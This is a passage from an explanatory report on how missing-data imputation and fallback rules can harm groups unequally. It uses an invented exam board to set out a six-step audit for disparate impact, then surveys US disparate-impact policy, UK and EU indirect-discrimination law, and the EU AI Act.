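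More recent findings on accuracy also conflict. In *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis*, Tang, Harvey and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6,912 combinations of design choices to predict whether first-year students at an American university would return the next autumn. Dropping students with gaps in their data generally gave a better AUC than filling each gap with the most common value, whereas filling gaps improved accuracy in the college-completion studies. This may be because the most common value is a crude substitute, or because students with gaps are harder to predict and dropping them made the test easier. The university would still need predictions for those students. Tang and colleagues do not report how this choice affected fairness.

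Deleting records with missing data sometimes makes little difference. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) evaluates the company's own system for deciding whether a health insurer should approve a treatment in advance. The missing data were patients' demographic details, not inputs to the decision. Dropping patients with unknown details gave much the same results for sex, age and socio-economic status as keeping them in an "unknown" category. The results for race were less stable because fewer patients remained. This supports the company's findings for the first three characteristics, but the margin of error for race is too wide to rule out a difference.

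### When group membership helps

Many researchers add group membership to an imputation to make it more accurate for a minority. Theory gives some support for this. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, worked out how far the best single fill-in value can favour one group over another. If data are missing by chance within each group, the difference between the groups' average squared errors is the size of

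(B's share of gaps − A's share of gaps) × (B's mean − A's mean)² + (A's variance − B's variance)

In the two-region example, region A has 80% of the new schools and region B has 20%, and their true adjustments are 5 marks apart. The schools within each region are identical, so the variances are zero. The formula gives (0.2 − 0.8) × 25 = −15, which is A's squared error of 1 minus B's of 16. If the new schools were evenly divided, the best single value would be halfway between the two regions' adjustments, and both regions would have the same error. Because of the variance term, a group can also have a larger error when its members differ more from one another.

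Jeong and colleagues suggest filling the gaps separately for each group if their means are far apart, where that is legal and ethical. Jeanselme and colleagues show that this can backfire, but the two results don't conflict, because the first assumes that within each group the missing values are like the recorded ones. Without that assumption, the average missing value in a group differs from the average recorded value by

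−ρ × σ / √(α × (1 − α))

where α is the share of the group with a recorded value, σ is the standard deviation of the group's values, and ρ is the correlation between having a recorded value and the value itself.

Suppose half of region B's schools have records and average +6, the pooled average is +2, and σ is 2 marks. If ρ is 0.3, the schools without records average 6 − 0.3 × 2 / 0.5 = 4.8, so the regional average is 1.2 marks too high and the pooled average is 2.8 too low. If ρ is 0.6, they average 3.6, so the regional average is 2.4 marks too high and the pooled average is 1.6 too low. The two errors are the same size when ρ is 0.5. That is a fairly strong correlation, so when a region is very different from the pool, the regional average is usually the better guess. When the difference is small, a weaker correlation is enough to make the regional average the worse guess.

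The experiments fit this pattern for the filled-in values, but the benefit is less reliable for predictions, as the guideline simulation and the intensive-care data both show. Whether to include group membership as an input to the prediction model is a separate choice. Tang and colleagues found that leaving race out had almost no effect on the AUC and slightly narrowed racial differences in error rates in some of their models.

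### Why no method wins everywhere

Jeong and colleagues prove that for some datasets and pairs of model types, no single imputation method allows both models to be reasonably fair and accurate. An agency that fills the gaps once and then passes the data to several teams using different types of model therefore can't guarantee a fair result for all of them.

They found the same in practice. On census data about income, one fairness-correcting algorithm did better when they filled the gaps with averages, while another did slightly better with values from similar people. On criminal-justice data, the second algorithm did much better with averages. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) extends this to methods that score how useful each training record is, so that a developer can keep only the highest-scoring ones. Across 12 imputation methods and 9 patterns of missing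 data, the choice of method affected how well different groups were represented among the records kept.

Filling gaps differently in training and in use can cause further harm. Suppose a developer fills gaps with the average from the training data but doesn't publish it, and an institution that buys the model uses its own average instead. Jeong and colleagues show that a model with no unfairness in training can become unfair this way. The possible harm grows with the share of people who have gaps and with the difference between the two sets of filled-in data.

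Knowing why data is missing would help in choosing how to fill it in. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses cause-and-effect diagrams to work out which quantities can be recovered from incomplete data. The paper assumes that the diagram is correct and warns that the results may be unpredictable if it isn't. In most of the studies on real data, the researchers did not know the true diagram.

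A developer can still try several methods and compare the predictions for each group, as Jeanselme and colleagues recommend. Comparing overall scores is not enough, because the method with the best score could still be the worst for a small group. *Comparison of Data Imputation Performance in Deep Generative Models*, for example, ranks methods for student data by the F1-score, a single measure of how well a model identifies the cases of interest.

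### Flags and models that need no imputation

For the intensive-care patients, adding a flag for missing data to the population average reduced the share of missed deaths in all six groups. Adding a flag to multiple imputation raised the overall AUC from about 0.74 to 0.79. Such improvements would be expected if doctors' decisions about which tests to order reflect how ill a patient seems.

The flag did not always narrow the gaps between groups. When multiple imputation used patients' sex, adding a flag raised the AUC from 0.726 to 0.772 for women and from 0.738 to 0.796 for men, so the gap doubled from 0.012 to 0.024. If fairness means equal performance, the flag made the model less fair, but it also improved predictions for women, who have little apparent reason to prefer the model without it. By contrast, one of Tang and colleagues' methods for balancing the training data greatly reduced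 racial differences in error rates, probably because it made the predictions poor for every race.

In the simulation, whether adding a flag helped depended on the cause of the gaps. When doctors' expectations caused them, adding a flag to the population average raised the minority's AUC from 0.641 to 0.773. When limited access caused them, adding a flag to multiple imputation with group membership lowered the minority's AUC from 0.795 to 0.694. In that version, only minority patients had gaps, and the gaps were unrelated to their health, so the flag probably led the model to give some minority patients a higher risk than others for no medical reason.

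Some models can use incomplete records without filling them in. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether a test result is above 5. Jeong and colleagues used trees that also learn, at each question, whether to send people with no answer left or right. They chose the trees to minimise prediction errors plus a penalty for differences between groups, and combined the votes of about 30 trees.

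The researchers tested decision trees that avoid imputation on three datasets, including a survey of American high-school students. In the parents' part of that survey, Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students had 6–7% more missing values than white and Asian students. The difference was 15% for questions about a second caregiver, because more students in the first group lived with a single parent. On the survey data, the trees were more accurate than the alternatives when the researchers allowed a larger difference in error rates between groups, but an existing algorithm with ordinary imputation achieved a smaller difference. The trees did better than every alternative on the criminal-justice data and tied with the best one on the income data. Avoiding imputation is therefore a reasonable option, but it does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and equal error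 rates. Like a flag that marks missing values, the trees also need past cases with the same gaps.

### From a missing test to a missing school record

The patients and students in these experiments lacked only some of their data, so the model could use the rest to partly make up for the gap. A school with no history in a subject lacks its whole record there. In the International Baccalaureate formula that the two teachers reconstructed, a wrong constant shifts every mark in a class by the same amount, so a poor fallback could have a larger effect than in these experiments.

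This also limits what the AUC can show about schools. If a fallback takes 5 marks from every student at a new school, the students stay in the same order, so an AUC calculated within that school does not change, even though some of them drop a grade. The share of missed deaths is a closer parallel because it depends on a common cut-off, like a grade boundary or a university offer.

The gaps also have a different cause. A new school usually has no record because it has just started teaching the course, not because anyone expected its results to be good or bad. If new schools resemble the established schools in their region, the limited-access simulation is the closest match, and a regional average should work well. If they differ, for instance because their teachers are still learning how to predict grades, a missing record is itself a sign that a school differs from the established ones.

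In that case the equivalent of a flag would be a separate adjustment for schools in their first year, fitted to data from earlier first-year schools whose students sat the exams. An exam board that gains new schools every year should have this data. The adjustment would compare new schools with each other, which neither a pooled nor a regional average does, but it would still be wrong for a new school that was unlike other new schools. None of these experiments tested such an adjustment.

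## How to audit a fallback rule for disparate impact

An exam board could test a separate adjustment for first-year schools on its own past results. An outside auditor can use the same records to test the board's current fallback rule, if the board provides its formula and several years of marks. The six steps below are written for auditing an exam board, but an insurer or a benefits agency could use them with few changes.

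The invented board has 10,000 students in the two regions of the earlier example. It adjusts marks by +2 at every school with no history, but the correct adjustment is +1 in region A and +6 in region B. This time, region B has far more new schools for its size.

| | Region A | Region B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Students in no-history schools | 160 (2%) | 400 (20%) | 560 (5.6%) |
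| Error of the fallback, in marks | +1 | −4 | |
| Effect on the average mark of all students | +0.02 | −0.8 | −0.144 |

A board that only compared this year's average with last year's would miss the harm, because a fall of 0.144 marks is too small to stand out from ordinary yearly changes.

### Step 1: List every fallback and log each use

The auditor starts with the code and the written policy, but these may not show every default, because software can supply one that nobody chose. To find the others, the auditor can take a complete student record, blank out one field at a time and rerun the system after each change. If the system still produces a grade without a coursework mark, it must be using something in place of the mark.

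For every use of a fallback, the board then logs the student and subject, the missing input, why it is missing, the value inserted, the pool that value came from, and the final grade. Each entry should cover one student's grade in one subject, because counting new schools would miss established schools teaching a subject for the first time. The log should also show how often the rule runs, since a supposed last resort can turn out to be the normal method, as income averaging did in Australia.

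The log should also include schools with thin records, since their estimates come partly from the pool. Ten schools that each take half their estimate from the pool together depend on it as much as five schools with no record. If the board logs the pool's weight in each grade, it can't claim that the fallback is rare when many schools partly depend on it.

### Step 2: Tabulate coverage by region and group

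Overall coverage in the example is 94.4%, but it is 98% in region A and only 80% in region B. Region B has a fifth of the students but 71% of those who depend on the fallback.

The auditor should repeat the table for other groups, such as school types, languages of instruction and income levels, and for combinations of these groups. Suppose B has 800 students in rural state schools, including all 400 of its students without a school history. Coverage for those 800 students is then 50%, which neither the regional table nor a table by school type would show.

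Low coverage shows where an error would affect the most people. The auditor needs the masking test to find out whether there is an error.

### Step 3: Run a masking test

The test uses a past year in which students sat the exams.

1. Choose an established school and hide its whole history. Remove its results from the pool as well, or they will help to predict themselves.
2. Apply the fallback rule to that year's coursework marks and predicted grades.
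3. Subtract each student's real exam result from the estimate to get the signed error.
4. Repeat this for every established school, then average the errors by region and group.

Hiding the results of randomly chosen students would not work, because the rest of the school's record would still reveal its adjustment.

The auditor should also run the normal formula with the history left in. Suppose a student's true result is 66, the normal formula gives 65 and the fallback gives 61. The total error is −5 marks, but the normal formula would have produced an error of −1, so the fallback is responsible for the other −4.

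If every school has 20 students, A has 392 established schools and B has 80. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 6 marks for the fallback's errors at individual schools. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that it would contain the true average in 95% of repeated tests.

| Masked schools | Number | Average signed error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 392 | +1.0 | +0.4 to +1.6 |
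| Region B | 80 | −4.0 | −5.3 to −2.7 |
| Minority-language schools in B | 5 | −4.0 | −11.4 to +3.4 |

Each school counts as one observation, however many students it has, because a wrong adjustment shifts the whole class's grades together. The interval for the five minority-language schools includes both zero and a loss of a whole grade. Five schools are too few to tell whether the rule is biased against them, so it would be wrong to report "no bias found". The remedy is to add data from more years or subjects.

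The main weakness of the test is that established schools with their history hidden may differ from new schools. Their teachers already know the course, for example. If the records go back far enough, a better test is to apply the fallback to the first exam year of schools that have since become established, using only the data available at the time. A school that opened in 2016 had no history then, but the board now knows how its students did. This test covers fewer schools, but all of them were new in the year being tested.

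It also helps to calculate how different the new schools would have to be to overturn the result. In the example, the loss in B disappears only if the new schools there need +2 marks, 4 fewer than the region's established schools. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend that researchers state and justify their assumptions about why data are missing, and a figure like this makes the assumption easy to challenge.

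### Step 4: Rerun the decisions under other fallbacks

Students receive grades, so a wrong mark matters most when it crosses a grade boundary. If grade bands are 10 marks wide and marks are spread evenly within them, an error of 1 mark changes one grade in ten and an error of 4 marks changes four in ten. In region A, 16 of the 160 students without a school history gain a grade, which is 0.2% of the region. In region B, 160 of the 400 lose one, which is 8%. (This ignores students already in the lowest grade, who have none to lose.)

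The auditor then reruns the grades under other fallbacks.

| Fallback for no-history schools | Adjustment | Wrong grades in A | Wrong grades in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average of past candidates | +2 | 16 too high | 160 too low |
| No adjustment | 0 | 16 too low | 240 too low |
| Average giving the regions equal weight | +3.5 | 40 too high | 100 too low |
| Average weighted by where the new schools are | +4.6 | 57 too high | 57 too low |
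| Regional averages | +1 and +6 | none | none |

The fourth rule leaves the overall average mark right, yet 57 students in B still lose a grade. The regional averages look perfect only because the new schools in the example resemble the older ones. If B's new schools needed only +3, 120 grades would be too high under its regional average, and 40 would be too low under the pooled average.

These counts also use the same error for every school in a region. Suppose that the fallback is 10 marks too low at the schools attended by half of B's new students, and 2 marks too high at the schools attended by the other half. The average error is still −4 marks, but 200 students lose a grade and 40 gain one. The auditor should therefore report losses and gains separately, as well as the net loss of 160 grades.

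In a year without exams, nobody knows which grades are right, but the auditor can still count how many depend on the choice of rule. Replacing the pooled average with regional averages would change 176 grades, 160 of them in B.

### Step 5: Compare adverse outcomes by group

The auditor should choose the outcomes and groups before looking at the results. With 40 comparisons and 95% intervals, about two will show an apparent difference by chance even if the system treats everyone alike. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines audits that use a rule fixed in advance to choose which correction to recommend, which makes it harder to pick a convenient answer afterwards.

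In the example, 8% of students in B lose a grade and nobody in A does. A ratio would require dividing by zero, so the difference of 8 percentage points is the better measure. The 8% is exact for this one year, given the errors from the masking test. The confidence interval shows how much it might vary by chance in other years under the same rule. Treating the 2,000 students as independent gives an interval of 6.8% to 9.2%, which is too narrow because all the losses come from 20 schools. Repeatedly sampling whole schools at random instead widens the interval to roughly 4.7% to 11.3%.

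A lost grade doesn't always affect what a student can do next, so the auditor should also count a consequence, such as missing a university offer. Suppose a tenth of the students at new schools belong just above the grade boundary for their offers, and another tenth just below it. In B, 40 students belong just above the boundary, and the rule moves 16 of them below it. In A, the rule moves about 2 students above the boundary who belong below it. Another 144 students in B lose a grade but keep their places, although the lower grade stays on their certificates.

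### Step 6: Track appeals by data status

For each appeal, the board should record whether the student's grade came from the fallback rule. The auditor should then check whether students with fallback grades appeal more or less often than other students, and whether their appeals succeed at a different rate.

| Region B | No-history schools | Established schools |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 400 | 1,600 |
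| Appeals | 12 (3%) | 80 (5%) |
| Successful appeals | 9 (75% of appeals) | 16 (20% of appeals) |

Students at the new schools appeal less often, but three-quarters of their appeals succeed, so many who did not appeal probably had a good case too. Of the 160 students who wrongly lost a grade, only 9 got it back. A new school's staff may not know the procedure, and some families can't afford a fee, so a low appeal rate does not necessarily mean that students are satisfied. The auditor should therefore review a random sample of students who did not appeal.

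The auditor should also check that appeals are not decided by comparing a fallback result with the same pooled data that produced it, as may have happened in the International Baccalaureate's 2020 appeals. The log should also record dates, because a correction helps a student much less after universities have filled their places.

### When group data or true grades are missing

The board can tell a school's region from its address, but it may not know the students' ethnicity or family income. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* notes that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, and that the gaps can differ between groups.

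When some students' ethnicity is unrecorded, the safest approach is to report a range. Suppose the board has recorded 200 students as members of a minority, 20 of whom (10%) lost a grade. Another 100 students have no recorded ethnicity, and 15 of them lost a grade. If those 15 all belong to the minority and the other 85 do not, the minority's true rate is 35 out of 215, or 16%. If the 85 belong to the minority and the 15 do not, it is 20 out of 285, or 7%. The true rate lies between these limits, whatever the reason for the missing records. Guessing ethnicity from neighbourhoods gives a single figure but can understate differences between groups, as it probably did in the American estimates of people without credit scores.

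The United States is losing one large source of group data. In July the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2026), proposed abolishing employers' reports on the make-up of their workforce. On 8 December it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC had collected these figures since 1966.

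Missing exams are a harder problem than missing group labels because without exams there are no true grades to compare with the estimates. The board therefore has to run the masking test on earlier years before it uses the rule. Afterwards, examiners could independently grade a random sample of work from new and established schools without knowing which type of school each piece came from. They may be stricter or more lenient than exam marking would have been, but if the calculated grades fall much further below theirs at new schools than at established ones, the fallback is the likely cause.

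### Choosing a remedy

**A better-matched pool** is the easiest remedy. For region B, the board could use the average adjustment of earlier first-year schools there. If those schools' adjustments have a standard deviation of 6 marks, an average over nine schools is typically wrong by 6 ÷ √9 = 2 marks, against 4 for the pooled average. An average over three schools would still be slightly more accurate than the pooled average, but an average over two would be slightly less accurate. A board with too few matching schools could give more weight to the schools in the pool that most resemble the new ones. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* reviews an experiment in which a reweighting method reduced the unfairness from non-random gaps but slightly reduced accuracy.

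Reporting a wider margin of uncertainty is more honest than printing a single grade, but it does not correct a bias, because the range is centred on the wrong mark. Its value depends on how universities use it. If they accepted any student from a no-history school within 6 marks of the boundary, everyone in B who deserved a place would get one, but so would students in B who were up to 2 marks short and students in A who were up to 7 marks short.

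Human review works best if the board aims it at likely errors. An error of up to 5 marks can wrongly lower a student's grade only if it leaves their calculated mark within 5 marks below a grade boundary. In the example, 280 of the 560 students at no-history schools are in that range. At an hour per student, seven examiners could read their work in a 40-hour week. The examiners should see the work before the calculated grade, or they may simply confirm that grade. Reviewing only the formula's inputs would add nothing, since the formula has already used them.

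**More evidence** can replace the pool altogether. Each new school could set its students a short common test that examiners mark centrally. If individual results on that test differ from final exam results by about 10 marks in either direction, the differences mostly cancel when averaged over a class of 20, leaving an error of about 10 ÷ √20 = 2.2 marks in the school's adjustment. The board could use only the class average, so that no student's grade would depend on one bad test. A late exam is better for a student who prefers to be judged individually, but it can come too late for admissions. Institutions should get the evidence themselves where they can. Centrelink, for example, could have asked employers for payroll records.

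The board could also make **no automated decision**. It would then have to offer the student another way to get a grade, whereas an agency that can't show that someone owes a debt can leave the person alone.

The invented board could sensibly use earlier first-year schools as the pool and have examiners review students just below a grade boundary. If the masking test still left the error for some group uncertain by a whole grade, the common test would be worth running.

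### The four-fifths guideline in the United States

American courts developed the doctrine of disparate impact mainly in employment cases. It began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, according to *DOJ opinion calls disparate impact theory unconstitutional*, an article from SHRM, an association of personnel managers.

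The best-known numerical test for disparate impact comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) in the Code of Federal Regulations. Federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This is a rule of thumb for hiring and promotion. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people.

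The guideline is a poor test for fallback rules. Suppose 60% of students in both regions deserve the grade they need for university. After the fallback, 59.2% of students in B and 60.0% in A get it, a ratio of 0.99. Even if the fallback denied the grade to every student at B's new schools, B's rate would fall only to 48%, a ratio of 0.8. When two groups would otherwise do equally well, a fallback that harms only one of them can't push the ratio below that group's coverage. Comparing only students at schools with no history gives a ratio of about 0.9, which still passes. The masking test and the count of changed grades detect the harm easily.

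### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability. The main law in education is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation has since done the same.

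The U.S. Department of Education followed in July 2026. It argued that the old provisions let demographic data alone establish a violation and pushed schools towards racial balancing. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, explain that the department's civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination. They expect a legal challenge and note that state civil rights laws remain in force. Students can't sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties may not.

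Employment falls under a different part of the act, Title VII, whose text covers disparate impact. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department, people bringing a claim must show that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative that would produce fewer of them. It says the employer needs to show only that the practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

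A lawyer quoted by SHRM points out that the opinion does not itself change the statute. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers not to treat it as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools. The audit steps also suit the stricter standard, because the masking test separates the fallback's effect from that of the main model, and rerunning decisions under other rules identifies alternatives.

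The EEOC also plans to rescind its own part of the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda scheduled a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and the commission says this would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal was at the White House for review in October. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules.

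### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the European Union

British and EU law use the term *indirect discrimination*, and neither sets a numerical threshold like four-fifths. Under section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The act also covers bodies that award qualifications, such as exam boards. An exam board could easily show that keeping grades comparable is a legitimate aim, but it would have more trouble showing that its fallback was proportionate if it already held the data for a fairer one.

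The UK Supreme Court made indirect discrimination claims easier to prove in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Older candidates and ethnic minority candidates had passed a civil service promotion test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The court held that they did not have to explain why. Students could therefore rely on an auditor's figures without knowing how the formula caused the difference, though each would still have to show that they had personally suffered the disadvantage.

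Region is not a protected characteristic, so the loss in region B would matter under this law only if it fell more heavily on, say, one ethnic group. The same is true of the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers education. But a rule tied to a place can still count as ethnic discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian company that had hung electricity meters at least 6 metres up in a mainly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The court held that this could be discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, even against a non-Roma shopkeeper there.

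Secrecy can also count against an institution. In *Danfoss* (1989), the same court held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A board that kept its fallback formula secret might face a similar argument.

### Legal limits on group-specific values

Using a different fallback value for each group can reduce error and still be illegal. A British exam board that adjusted students' grades differently because of their race would be committing *direct* discrimination, and it could not justify this by showing that the adjustments were accurate. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011), which ended separate premiums for men and women even where claims data supported them. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores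 by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Regional values are usually safer because region is not a protected characteristic, but they become risky if a board chooses its regions to stand in for ethnic groups. The usual solution is to use sensitive data to test the rule but not to set its values. If the test shows that a minority loses marks, the board can look for a neutral cause, such as new schools or cautious teachers, and correct for it.

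### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act imposes duties that apply even if nobody brings a claim. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they decide admission to education or evaluate what students have learned. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in education qualifies. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, prevent and correct those biases, and identify gaps in the data. It will also require the data to reflect the geographical setting where the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. A pool of data drawn mostly from another region might not meet that requirement.

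These duties will not apply to education and the other uses on the same list until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system lawfully on the market before the duties start can generally stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. It's unclear whether refitting a pooled formula each year would count as a significant change.

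The EU's AI Act may not cover a simple formula. Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 exclude some basic prediction systems from the definition of AI, including one that always predicts a historical average. The act could therefore cover a sophisticated fallback rule but not a cruder and perhaps less fair one. Data protection law, which Norway's data protection authority invoked against the International Baccalaureate, applies to both kinds of rule.

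Auditors can already use the new regulation's wider legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it now covers organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them, and that it includes systems that are not high-risk. These organisations may process data such as ethnicity only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

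The board may not let other parties see sensitive data, so an outside auditor can write the code for the masking test and the group comparisons, have the board run it on its own computers, and receive only the totals. Breaking results down by region does not require permission to use sensitive data, because region is not legally classed as sensitive.
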